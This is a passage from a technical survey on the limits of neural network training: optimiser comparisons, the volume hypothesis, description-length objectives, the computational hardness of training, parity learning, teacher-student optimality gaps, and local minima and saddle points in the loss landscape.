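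- On test loss with early stopping, the two methods were comparable. The quasi-Newton average was 0.097 for the fully connected network and 0.042 for LeNet.
- When quasi-Newton training went on past its best point, the test loss rose sharply in every architecture except the autoencoder.

The weights at the lowest training loss were also more spread out. Their standard deviation was 0.23 for the quasi-Newton method and 0.14 for SGD in the fully connected network, and 0.73 and 0.32 in the LSTM.

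If the best function is the one with the lowest training loss, these results count against SGD, because another method reached a much lower loss with the same architecture. They favour SGD only if loss on new examples matters instead, and there the two methods tied. The tie is weaker support than it seems, because quasi-Newton methods also follow gradients. Both searches move downhill from a random start, so both could miss the same better function, as momentum and Adadelta did on the sawtooth. The comparison also can't explain why SGD overfits less, because the two methods differ both in their use of curvature and in the noise from small batches.

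The warning that lower training loss brings worse functions applies mainly to networks that train many times on a dataset small enough to overfit. If a network sees each example only once, the loss on each batch is a fair estimate of the population loss, so a method that lowers it faster is also improving the function on new data.

### Choosing a fitting network at random

If the training loss does not separate good functions from bad ones, either the optimiser or the architecture must. The optimiser may favour good functions among those that fit the data. Alternatively, most weight settings that fit the data may compute good functions, so the method of finding one hardly matters. This second idea is the volume hypothesis, which *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) presents as a challenge to the conventional view that gradient descent deserves the credit.

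One way to test how much the optimiser contributes is to remove it. Guess-and-check draws all of a network's weights at random and keeps the network only if it gets every training example right. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) compared SGD with several gradient-free methods. When the training set was small, the gradient-free methods reached a test accuracy comparable to SGD's. Chiang and colleagues credit the architecture with most of the networks' success on new data and treat the optimiser's influence as secondary.

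Guess-and-check experiments have to be tiny because the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of examples. Random guessing between two classes gets 16 labels right about once in 65,000 attempts and 32 labels right about once in 4.3 billion, so nobody can run guess-and-check on the whole of CIFAR-10.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found a flaw in its choice of starting weights. They trained 2,000 LeNet networks with SGD to tell the digits 0 and 7 apart from 16 training images, and drew random networks until 2,000 of them got the same 16 images right. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, drawn evenly between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% on new images and guess-and-check 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that are standard in practice, SGD rose to 96.3%,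 while guess-and-check barely changed.

The large starting weights made SGD almost stop as soon as it got the training labels right. They produce large outputs, and the loss on a correctly classified example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the correct class's output minus the other's. At m = 10 the loss is 0.000045 and the gradient is equally small. Guess-and-check is unaffected, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number changes the size of the outputs but not which class has the larger one. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had accepted, and in almost all cases it made them better on new images.

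They then changed the size of the networks to see which of the two effects was responsible for what:

- Wider networks did better under SGD but about the same under guess-and-check, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser.
- Deeper networks did worse under guess-and-check, and either worse or no better under SGD. They attribute this to the architecture, and only for small training sets.

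The volume hypothesis has stronger support in theory than in these numbers. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) study what they call the "dumbest possible" learning rule, which picks weights at random from all those that fit the data. They assume that a small network, with w units per layer, can explain the data, and ask what the rule gives in a much larger network with W units per layer and D layers.

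A simplified version of the argument compares two probabilities. The large network computes the right function if w units in each layer do the work of the small network and ignore the rest. Each of those units has W incoming weights, so about wWD weights need particular values, within some tolerance, and the others can be almost anything. If each constrained weight falls within its tolerance with probability 1/q, a random network is good with probability of about q^(−wWD). A bad network, which is wrong on a fraction ε of new inputs, fits n random examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). Good networks therefore outnumber bad ones among those that fit once

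ε > wWD·log q / n

With w = 10, W = 1,000 and D = 10, 100,000 of the roughly ten million weights are constrained, and the bound on the error grows with the number of constrained weights rather than the total. Making the large network wider or deeper still raises the bound, but only in proportion to W and D. Madhow and Wang proved a result of this kind for continuous weights, whereas earlier proofs for deep networks required weights from a discrete list. In their version, log q also grows with the depth of the small network. They also proved that the random choice can still do well when an adversary corrupts some of the labels.

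No one can carry out this learning rule, so the theorem does not describe SGD directly. But it makes it plausible that a method with no preference for good functions would find them, provided that a simple explanation exists and there is enough data. Peleg and Hein's experiments suggest that SGD does better than such a method when data are scarce. Both findings support the claim that training usually returns a good function, but they do not show that it returns the best one. Peleg and Hein report a direct sign that it does not. Their narrowest network did much better on new images when trained on 400 images than when trained on a handful, so it could compute a better function than the ones SGD found from the small training sets. By the test described earlier, this is more a shortage of data than a failure of search, because the network fitted its training images perfectly in both cases.

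### When the objective is at fault

A more damaging reply is that, although training minimises its objective well, the minimum may not be worth having. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) studied the language aⁿbⁿ, whose strings are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. They generated each string at random, adding another a with probability 0.7 at each step and otherwise switching to the b's. The network had to predict each symbol from the ones before it.

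An LSTM with three memory cells and hand-written weights can predict perfectly when a string of a's followed by an equal number of b's will end. One cell adds 1 for every a and subtracts 1 for every b, and the string has to end when the count returns to zero. An LSTM multiplies its memory at every step by a factor between 0 and 1, so a factor even slightly below 1 would gradually shrink the count. Weights of 127 keep the factor so close to 1 that the shrinkage disappears.

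Lan and colleagues then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, which varied the amount of data, the starting weights, the regularisation (a penalty meant to prevent overfitting) and other settings. They picked the best network by its loss on held-out strings. The longest training string had 21 a's, and the network was correct up to 72. At 73 its count had leaked enough for it to accept a string that was one b short. They tested accuracy on strings with up to 1,500 a's, and compared the constructed weights with the trained ones under several objectives, taking the lowest value they found in the neighbourhood of each:

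| Network | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy plus L2 penalty | Description length | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed by hand | 0.358 | 37,200 | 3,920 | 100% |
| Best trained network | 0.358 | 42.3 | 5,880 | 77.33% |
| Best trained without early stopping or regularisation | 0.357 | 58.0 | 5,870 | 64.97% |

(The L2 penalty is 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights, and the accuracy shown is for plain cross-entropy.)

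On cross-entropy alone the three networks score almost the same, and the one with the lowest loss is the least accurate. This is because a finite sample never matches its source exactly. Of the 950 training strings, only about 27 would be expected to reach ten a's, and fewer than one to reach twenty. If 24 of those 27 happen to continue with an eleventh a, a network that predicts 0.89 at that point has a lower training loss than one that predicts the true 0.7. The exact rule therefore cannot be the minimum. The L2 penalty moves the minimum further from the exact rule, because it heavily penalises the large weights that keep the count from leaking.

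More data would help with the accidents of sampling, but not much with the long strings. A string with at least 73 a's has a probability of about 5 in a trillion, so the network's failures on such strings barely raise even the population loss. The exact rule has the lowest population loss, but a leaky counter comes so close that the loss gives almost no advantage to the exact rule. If the function worth having is the one that follows the intended rule, training did not find it here, and a perfect optimiser with the same objective would not have found it either.

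Lan and colleagues propose a different objective, minimum description length, which is the number of bits needed to write down the network plus the number needed to encode the data using it. They write each weight as a fraction, so 1/10 takes fewer bits than 1,117/50,000, even though 1/10 is the larger number. Under this objective the constructed network has the better score, and it sits at the lowest point of the neighbourhood they plotted. They checked that neighbourhood only along two random directions. They accept that L1 (a penalty on the absolute size of the weights) or L2 might have better minima with perfect accuracy elsewhere, though they think it unlikely.

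In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started from perfect weights, so the optimiser did not have to find them. They trained small recurrent networks by gradient descent on aⁿbⁿ and two similar languages, with L1, L2 or no penalty. Training consistently moved the networks away from the perfect solution and made them worse on the test strings. With a genetic algorithm, which changes networks at random and keeps the ones that score best, the description-length objective mostly kept the perfect weights or found simpler ones. Under the usual objectives, the increase in test loss was small when only the weights could change, at most 1.3% above the best possible on the three simplest languages, but larger when the algorithm could also change the architecture. On a fragment of English, the network without a penalty ended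 39.4% above the best possible loss, compared with 2.0% for the description-length network.

In these experiments, gradient descent moved away from perfect weights when it had them, which weakens the claim that training misses better functions through poor search. It also weakens the claim that training finds the functions worth having. Gradient descent is still partly responsible, though, because it cannot minimise description length directly. The number of bits needed to write a weight as a fraction jumps when the weight changes slightly, so description length has no useful gradient, and gradient-based training has to use a smoother substitute. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) avoided gradients by evolving their networks, and obtained small ones that they could prove correct on aⁿbⁿ for strings of any length. The same method failed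 on a language of nested brackets of two kinds, which Abudy and colleagues attributed to the limits of the search.

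## The case that the limit is the cost of search, not the gradient

The genetic algorithm that failed on nested brackets used no gradients, so something else must have caused its failure. A third view of the shortfall, based on cases like this, is that every method needs a lot of computation to find the best weights because a network has an enormous number of possible settings. Complexity theory generally supports this view. The evidence against it is a few problems that another method solves with little computation and gradient descent does not.

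### Training three units is already hard

Blum and Rivest (1988), in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, studied a network with n inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. All three units are threshold units, which output 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a certain level and 0 otherwise. Blum and Rivest asked whether any weights make the network classify every example in a given list correctly.

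Anyone who has such weights can check them quickly, so the problem is in the class NP. Blum and Rivest proved that it is also NP-complete, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists think none exists.

The proof turns a known NP-complete puzzle, set splitting, into training data. The puzzle gives some items and some lists of those items, and asks for a division of the items into two groups such that no list lies entirely in one group. The network gets one input per item, and the examples are:

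- all inputs off, with label 1;
- for each item, only that item's input on, with label 0;
- for each list, the inputs of its items on, with label 1.

With three items and the lists {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the groups {1, 3} and {2} solve the puzzle and also give the weights. Hidden unit A has weights −1, 3 and −1, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold of −1/2. It outputs 0 for item 1 alone and for item 3 alone, and 1 for the other examples. Hidden unit B has weights 3, −1 and 3 and the same threshold, and outputs 0 for item 2 alone and 1 for the other examples. If the output unit gives 1 when A and B both do, and 0 otherwise, the network labels every example correctly.

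Adding the list {1, 3} makes the puzzle unsolvable, because two of the three items must share a group. No weights fit the examples either. Two of the single-item examples, say items 1 and 3, must get their 0 from the same hidden unit. That unit outputs 1 when all inputs are off, so its level is below zero. It outputs 0 for each item alone, so each item's weight is no higher than this negative level, and the sum of the two weights is below it. The unit therefore outputs 0 for the list {1, 3}, which should get a 1. Blum and Rivest added a few inputs and examples to force the output unit to combine A and B in this way. A program that could always tell whether suitable weights exist could therefore solve every set-splitting puzzle.

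Blum and Rivest concluded that "those looking for perfect training algorithms" cannot avoid the difficulty by using simple or regular networks. They left open whether the result extends to sigmoid units.

### Harder than NP

Later proofs place general training in the class ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals. This class contains the problems that amount to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It includes every problem in NP, and most researchers believe it is strictly larger than NP. One reason is that a solution may be irrational, as with x² = 2, so there may be no short answer to check.

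Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, proved that training is among the hardest problems in ∃ℝ if the architecture can have any pattern of connections. They conjectured that the same holds for fully connected networks with one hidden layer. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, confirmed this for ReLU networks with only two inputs and two outputs, so the difficulty does not depend on an unusual architecture. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) adds that with activation functions such as the sigmoid, which polynomials cannot describe, the problem might be undecidable, meaning that no program could always answer it correctly, however long it ran.

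### What worst-case proofs leave out

Under the usual assumptions, these theorems rule out a fast method that works for every dataset. They do not show that photographs or text are hard to fit, because the proofs use datasets constructed to encode hard problems. Bertschinger and colleagues note that people usually design networks to make training easier.

The theorems also concern exact questions about a network of limited size. With one hidden unit per example, Zhang and colleagues' construction fits any labels after little more than sorting the examples. Blum and Rivest's problem is not hard when the number of inputs is small. A single threshold unit with d inputs can divide N examples in at most roughly N^d ways, so for a fixed d a program can try every pair of divisions in polynomial time. Their proof does not explain the failures Gamst and Walker reported, because the sawtooth network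 had only one input.

A theorem about all methods does not show how they compare. Gradient descent might do as well as any computationally feasible method, or it might do far worse. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a problem that gradient descent cannot solve but another method can solve with little computation.

### A parity gives the gradient almost nothing to follow

Parity is such a problem. Someone secretly chooses a subset of the n input bits, and the label is −1 if an odd number of the chosen bits are 1, and +1 otherwise. The learner sees random inputs with their labels and has to predict the labels of new ones.

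Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on parities of randomly chosen subsets of n bits. The networks had 10n hidden units, and 3n/2 are enough to compute any such parity. Accuracy after a given number of training steps fell as n grew, and at around n = 30 the networks did no better than guessing.

Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. For example, adding bit 7 to the chosen subset flips the label on the half of inputs where bit 7 is 1. A guess that has all but one of the bits right therefore scores no better than a random guess, so the learner has no way to tell that it is close.

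The same fact limits the gradient. Let p be the network's output, g the gradient of that output with respect to the weights, and h the target parity. With squared error, the gradient of the population loss is

E[p·g] − E[h·g]

where E is the average over all inputs. Only E[h·g] depends on which parity is the target. It measures how much g resembles h, and the 2ⁿ parities behave like perpendicular directions. The squared lengths of a vector's projections onto perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than its own squared length, so the sum of ‖E[h·g]‖² over all parities is at most E‖g‖². If G² is an upper limit on E‖g‖², averaging over the 2ⁿ parities gives

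variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G²/2ⁿ

At n = 30 there are 1,073,741,824 candidate parities, and the part of the gradient that depends on which one is the target is typically no larger than G/32,768. A gradient computed from a batch of B examples has a sampling error of roughly G/√B, so the batch would need about a billion examples, as many as there are different inputs, to bring the error down to that size. The bound holds for any architecture, so a deeper or wider network does not help.

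Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the subset almost at once. Let sᵢ be 1 if bit i is in the subset and 0 if not. Each example then gives an equation in which 0 stands for any even number and 1 for any odd number. With three bits, suppose the inputs 010, 110 and 011 have an odd, odd and even number of 1s in the subset. The equations are s₂ = 1, s₁ + s₂ = 1 and s₂ + s₃ = 0, so s₁ = 0 and s₃ = 1, and the subset is bits 2 and 3. With 30 bits, 40 random examples determine the subset more than 999 times in 1,000, and solving the equations takes tens of thousands of elementary operations.

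Search takes little compute here and gradient descent still fails, so the compute needed for search cannot be the explanation. Multiplication is a similar case, because people know an exact method that takes little compute and the question is whether training finds it.

Defenders of the view that search is the limit can reasonably reply that Gaussian elimination works only because someone already knows that the target is a parity and that the labels are perfect. If one label in ten is wrong and n = 300, the chance that 300 examples are all labelled correctly is about 2 in 100 trillion, and a single wrong equation can ruin the solution. No fast method is known for learning noisy parities, with or without gradients, and cryptographers have built schemes on the assumption that none exists.

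But the difficulty of learning from noisy labels does not explain why gradient descent fails on clean ones. Abbe and Sandon (2020) point out in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that exponentially small noise in the gradient is enough to make full gradient descent fail. Gaussian elimination would still work with the same amount of noise in the labels, because rounding removes it.

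### Parities of a few bits

Training works much better when the subset is small. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on parities of k = 2, 3 or 4 bits out of n = 10, 20 or 30. They used 15 configurations, including ordinary ReLU networks and single-unit networks with a wave-shaped activation function. For every combination of settings, there was at least one learning rate at which SGD reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials.

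This fits the bound above. There are only 4,060 ways to choose 3 bits out of 30, so the part of the gradient that depends on the answer can be as large as G/64 instead of G/32,768.

Barak and colleagues compared the number of steps SGD took with a known limit for statistical query algorithms, which learn only from averages over many examples. With constant noise, any such algorithm needs on the order of nᵏ queries to find k relevant bits. SGD's step count was close to that limit, growing as n raised to a power proportional to k. ReLU networks with only k hidden units also succeeded if each batch had at least 16 examples, so the result does not depend on a surplus of weights.

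Barak and colleagues traced SGD's success to a small difference between the average gradients for relevant and irrelevant bits. SGD amplifies this difference step by step, while the loss and accuracy still look like those of random guessing. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a network is stuck. SGD does not seem to be searching at random, because a random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one. Some of the million trials would then have succeeded very early, but none did.

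These results support the view that the limit is the computation needed for search, but only for a limited class of methods. SGD needs roughly as much computation as any method based on averages must use, and for noisy labels nobody knows a much faster method. With clean labels, however, elimination needs only a few dozen examples. The good scaling also held only on small problems, and the exponent got worse as n grew.

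### The same function with and without shared weights

Parity is an artificial task, and its difficulty comes from the choice of target. *Weight Sharing is Crucial to Succesful Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) instead keeps the target fixed and changes which weights must be equal.

Their input consists of several patches, each with 75 numbers (or 100 for patches of MNIST images). The target applies one secret weight vector to every patch and passes each result through tanh, which gives one number between −1 and 1 per patch. It then combines these numbers in one of three ways:

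| Target | Shared weights | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Number from the first patch | learned | learned |
| Product of five patches' numbers | not learned | not learned |
| Sum of the two | learned quickly | only the first-patch part learned |

A network with shared weights has one adjustable vector for all patches, as in a convolutional network, so it has the same architecture as the target. A network with separate weights has one vector per patch. It can compute everything the shared network can, because its vectors can all be equal, so representation doesn't explain the difference. SGD trained both networks for 3,000 steps on ample data, so overfitting doesn't explain it either. The pattern was similar for random inputs and for MNIST patches, and whether or not the networks also had to learn how to combine the numbers.

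The product is hard to learn because the gradient for one patch's vector is multiplied by how well the other four already match the secret vector. Random vectors with 75 entries typically have a cosine of about 1/√75, so four such factors multiply to about 1/5,600. The gradient from the first-patch term has no such factor, so the first patch's vector quickly moves towards the secret one. If all patches share that vector, this also makes the product correct, but with separate vectors the other four get almost no signal.

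Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah proved a version of this for gradient descent when the way of combining the numbers is known. The number of steps grows exponentially with the number of patches in the product if the weights are separate, but only polynomially if they are shared.

The result counts against the view that the limit is the computation search requires, because training the shared network and copying its weight vector to every patch finds good separate weights with little computation. As with Gaussian elimination, though, this method relies on knowing something about the answer, in this case that all patches need the same weights. This suggests that much of the computation a search requires depends on what is known in advance, and an architecture is one way of supplying that knowledge.

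### When SGD runs another algorithm

Abbe and Sandon's earlier *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) notes that the bound on the gradient does not prove that SGD can never learn parities, because the gradients on a list of individual examples contain enough information to reconstruct the parity.

Abbe and Sandon then proved, much more generally, that if some algorithm can learn a class of functions in polynomial time from polynomially many examples, SGD can too, on some network of polynomial size and with almost the same accuracy. The result requires SGD to use one example per step and the network to start from specially built weights.

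The proof makes the network behave like a computer. A program that learns from examples reads an example, updates its memory and moves on to the next, and a circuit of moderate size can carry out each update. Abbe and Sandon build this circuit into the network:

- The circuit's units stay on flat parts of their activation function, where the gradient is zero, so SGD never changes the circuit.
- Other weights serve as memory. Whether such a weight is positive or negative records one bit.
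- Control units determine whether a gradient reaches a memory weight. When it does and the network's output is wrong, one SGD step multiplies the weight by −1, which flips the bit.
- Two extra random input bits supply the randomness that the scheme needs.

SGD on such a network can learn parities, but full gradient descent cannot, because it averages over all examples and so mixes together the details that the program needs. Abbe and Sandon proved that full gradient descent with slight noise fails on parities for large n, even with almost 2^(n/10) steps. That is about 10³⁰ steps at n = 1,000 but would be only 8 at n = 30, so the theorem does not explain the failed experiments of 2017.

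The special starting weights considerably weaken the argument. They do not depend on the function to be learned, but they contain a complete learning algorithm, and SGD only writes to that algorithm's memory. If the network solves a parity, it does so by running Gaussian elimination. Nobody trains networks this way, and Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to. They also conjecture that networks with ordinary random starting weights fail to learn, in any polynomial number of steps, targets that such networks barely resemble at the start.

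The theorem still rules out a blanket claim that SGD is weaker than other efficient methods. Any proof that SGD falls short has to restrict something, such as the starting weights, the batch size or the precision of the gradient. The theorem does not contradict Blum and Rivest, because it guarantees only that SGD can do what some efficient algorithm can do, not that it finds the best weights.

### How close training comes to the best possible learner

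A direct way to measure the shortfall is to calculate how well any learner could do with the same data. This is possible when a "teacher" network with random weights labels the data and a "student" network learns from those labels. If the two have the same architecture, the teacher is the best function the student can compute. With limited, noisy data, however, the student may differ from the teacher simply because of estimation error.

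The fair comparison is with the statistically optimal, or Bayes-optimal, learner. It averages the predictions of every possible setting of the weights, each counted in proportion to its probability given the data and how the teacher was made. No other learner has a lower average squared error on new examples. A single setting drawn at random with these probabilities has twice that error.

Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, calculated this optimum for large networks whose width is proportional to the number of inputs, trained on a number of examples comparable to the number of weights. Their methods come from physics and are not fully rigorous, but simulations agree well with the results. With little data, the best learner only roughly approximates the teacher. Above a certain amount of data, a better solution appears, in which individual hidden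 units line up with the teacher's units, a change they call specialisation.

They then trained students with Adam on teachers whose hidden units all contributed equally to the output, using ten examples per hidden-layer weight. The error fell quickly, then plateaued for a long time. With tanh units, the plateau error matched that of the rough approximation. With ReLU units it was twice as high, equal to the error of a single random draw. Adam eventually approached the specialised solution, but the number of steps it needed grew exponentially with the number of inputs.

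With a ReLU teacher of 100 hidden units, a wider student with 500 got down to the error of the rough approximation, as if it averaged five separate networks, but remained far from the optimum.

Other methods got stuck too. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws weight settings according to their probability, quickly reached the rough approximation and then took exponentially long to leave it. But it uses gradients, so it is not an independent check. The Metropolis–Hastings method is a better check because it makes random changes and accepts or rejects them without using a gradient. Barbier and colleagues used it on networks whose hidden-layer weights could only be −1 or 1, and it found the specialised solution only when it started from the teacher's weights.

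This is the best experimental support for the view that the limit is the difficulty of search. A much better function exists and the data are sufficient to identify it, but methods with and without gradients fail to reach it in a reasonable time. Barbier and colleagues suspect a statistical-to-computational gap, meaning that no efficient algorithm can extract the answer even though the data contain it.

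The evidence is not proof, because all but one of these methods search by making small changes to the weights. The exception, a fast message-passing algorithm, by design cannot find the specialised solution. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, left open whether any polynomial-time method can beat this algorithm. Someone who had tried only step-by-step methods on noiseless parities would have wrongly concluded that the problem was hard for every method.

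The gap also depends on the teacher. When the strengths of the teacher's hidden units varied continuously, Barbier and colleagues found no clear evidence that specialisation was hard to reach. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) studied teachers with a few strong units and many weak ones. They calculated that the optimal learner learns the units one by one, from strongest to weakest, as the amount of data grows. If the strength of the i-th unit is proportional to 1/i, the number of units the optimal learner can learn grows with the square root of the number of examples per input dimension, until it has learned them all.

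Nguyen and Barbier trained students with Adam on a teacher of this kind, with 200 inputs and 100 hidden units. A student with about as many hidden units as the teacher had learnable ones improved with more data at nearly the same rate as the optimal learner. At two examples per hidden-layer weight, it beat a student as wide as the teacher. The wider student did worse because it used its extra units to fit noise, which is estimation error rather than a failure of search.

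Even with a lot of data, Adam left about 5% of the units unlearned, all of them among the weakest. Nguyen and Barbier could not tell whether every efficient method would miss these units too, or whether more training or a different learning rate would have found them.

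## Local minima and the shape of the loss landscape

When training stops short of the best weights, as Adam did on the weakest units in Nguyen and Barbier's experiments, the network may be at a bad local minimum, near a saddle point, or on a slope too gentle for visible progress. How often each happens depends on the loss landscape, the surface the loss forms over all possible weights. Theorists have proved a lot about this surface, only some of it reassuring, but mostly for networks much smaller or much wider than the ones people use.

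### A bad minimum worked by hand

Take a network with one input, one ReLU unit and a constant:

f(x) = a·relu(wx + b) + c

Suppose the training examples, written as (input, target), are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The weights a = w = 1 and b = c = 0 give f(x) = x, which fits them exactly.

If training starts with w = −1 and b = −1, the unit's sums are −1, −2 and −3, so it outputs 0 on every example and the network outputs the constant c. The best value of c is 1, the average target, which gives errors of 1, 0 and 1 and a mean squared error of 2/3. As in the stuck |x| network, any small change to w and b leaves the unit off, so only c affects the error, and c already has its best value. If w and b are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the unit is off on all three examples about 32% of the time.

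This minimum is flat. With a = 1, the weights can move from w = −1, b = −1 to w = 1, b = −2 while the loss stays at 2/3. At the end of this route, a slight increase in b switches the unit on at x = 2 and lowers the loss. Gradient descent can't take this route because the gradient is zero everywhere along it.

### Bad minima in which every unit works

Units that are off on all the data, often called dead units, are only one cause. In the 1980s many researchers believed that a network without hidden layers could not have bad local minima. Sontag and Sussmann (1989), in *Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima*, disproved this for a single tanh unit with four weights and a bias. Their training set has 125 examples, and all inputs and labels are 1 or −1. Because tanh(−u) = −tanh(u), flipping the signs of an input and its label leaves the error unchanged. If we use this fact and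 treat the bias as a fifth weight, the examples become:

- five patterns, each with three 1s and two −1s, that appear fifteen times with label 1 and once with label −1;
- the pattern of five 1s, which appears forty-five times with label −1.

If all five weights equal 1.354, the unit outputs 0.875 on each of the first five patterns, which minimises the squared error on each pattern's fifteen labels of 1 and one of −1. On the pattern of five 1s, the sum is 6.77, so the output is almost exactly 1 when it should be −1. The slope of tanh there is only about 0.000005, so the forty-five examples of this pattern contribute almost nothing to the gradient. A local minimum lies close to this point, with a total squared error of about 199, compared with 125 when every weight is zero.

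In *On the problem of local minima in backpropagation* (1992), Gori and Tesi gave a simple example in which backpropagation gets stuck although a solution with zero error exists. They also proved that backpropagation converges if the classes are linearly separable, meaning that a single weighted sum of the inputs can tell them apart. This guarantee covers only problems that don't need a hidden layer.

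The loss of a ReLU network can have local minima that are not global. Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local minima in training of neural networks*, used the one-unit network above with the examples (5, 2), (4, 1), (3, 0), (1, −3) and (−1, 3). The function relu(x − 3) fits the first three exactly and gives 0 on the other two, so its total squared error is 18. They proved that every small change to the weights either leaves the function unchanged or raises the error. The same network can also compute relu(−7x − 4), which has a lower error of 14.

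Their example with two units has the targets 5, 0, −1, −3, −4 and −5 at x = −1, 0, 1, 10, 11 and 12. One setting of the weights fits all six points and another is a bad local minimum:

relu(1 − 5x) − relu(x − 8) − 1 (exact fit)

relu(13/3 − 3x) − relu(x − 10) − 3 (total squared error 8/3)

In the second function, one unit fits the best straight line to the first three points and the other helps fit the last three exactly. Both units respond to the data, yet the gradient is zero. This minimum also lies in a flat region. Raising the constant from −3 to −5/3 and shifting the two biases to compensate leaves every output the same, and the loss can fall from there.

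Świrszcz and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to trap a network with sigmoid units in a poor local minimum. They succeeded with ten data points and two hidden units only after running gradient descent on the positions of the points as well. At the resulting minimum, the network classifies 40% of the points correctly, but with other weights it classifies 80% correctly.

Bad local minima also occur in a less contrived setting. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2018) considers normally distributed inputs and a target that is a sum of k ReLU units with perpendicular directions. It gives a computer-assisted proof that a network of the same form has bad local minima for every k from 6 to 20. In experiments, gradient descent often ended in these minima, and more often as k grew. Adding a few extra units made this much rarer, although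 Zimmermann and colleagues' three-unit target shows that bad minima can remain at every width.

Larger networks also inherit points with zero gradient from smaller ones. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, proved this for networks with one hidden layer. If the gradient is zero and we split a hidden unit with output weight a into two copies with output weights λa and (1 − λ)a, the network computes the same function and the gradient stays zero for every λ. A single point in the small network therefore becomes a line of points in the larger one. Fukumizu and Amari suggest that such lines can cause the long plateaus in loss curves.

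*Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (Petzka and Sminchisescu, 2021) constructs suboptimal local minima for deep sigmoid networks. These minima lie in connected flat regions, each with a path out along which the loss never rises. The paper also proves that in extremely wide networks whose layers narrow after the widest one, every suboptimal local minimum lies in such a region. However, the gradient need not point towards the path out.

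### Saddle points and the spin-glass analogy

The best-known argument that large networks avoid bad minima is that almost all points with zero gradient are saddle points. At a local minimum, the loss cannot curve downwards in any direction. If each of 100 directions were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, only about one in 10³⁰ points with zero gradient would be a minimum.

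Dauphin, Pascanu and colleagues applied a result from physics in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014). In random functions of many variables, zero-gradient points with high values almost always have many downward directions, and those with few downward directions have values close to the lowest. If neural network losses behave the same way, the points where training stalls at a high loss are saddles, and nearly all local minima have a loss close to the lowest.

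Saddle points are a smaller obstacle than minima. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues proved in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) that for smooth losses and small enough steps, gradient descent almost never converges to a saddle with a direction of downward curvature. On the surface x² − y², gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies y by 1.2 at each step, so y grows from 0.000001 to more than 1 in 76 steps. Networks with many layers can have much flatter saddles, which can take far longer to escape.

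Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, made the link to physics explicit. The output of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from input to output, where each active path contributes its input value times the weights along it. They replaced the input values with independent random numbers and assumed that whether a path is active doesn't depend on the input. The loss then has the same form as the energy of a spin glass, a model of a disordered magnet. In the spin-glass model, local minima far above the lowest loss become exponentially rare as the network grows.

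The assumptions of independent paths and random inputs leave out most of what defines a neural network. A classifier with 3,072 inputs and three hidden layers of 512 units has about 400 billion paths to each output, and they cannot be independent because they all share the same 3,072 input values. Random inputs also contain no pattern to learn. Świrszcz and colleagues note that Choromanska and colleagues acknowledged that their own assumptions were unrealistic.

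*Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) proves without such assumptions that, for linear networks of any depth, every local minimum of the squared error is global. Linear networks have no activation functions, so they can compute only linear functions.

### Searching for critical points numerically

Dauphin and colleagues tested the claim about saddles directly. They trained small networks on shrunken images, searched for points where the gradient is zero, and counted the downward directions at each. Points with a higher loss had more downward directions, as expected from the random functions.

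Frye, Simon and colleagues (2021) showed in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* that searches for critical points, where the gradient is zero, are unreliable. These searches minimise the size of the gradient, which has bad local minima of its own. For example, the slope of the curve x³ + x is 3x² + 1, which is smallest at x = 0, where it equals 1. A search that minimises the slope stops there, although the curve has no point of zero slope.

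A network's loss can have regions where the gradient is not zero but the loss has no curvature along it, so a small step in that direction changes the loss without changing the gradient's size. Frye and colleagues found that the usual methods for finding critical points often end in or pass through such regions. Some published "critical points" may therefore be on slopes where gradient descent could have continued. This removes much of the experimental support for the claim that networks have no bad minima, though it doesn't show that they have any.

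### Networks with more units than examples

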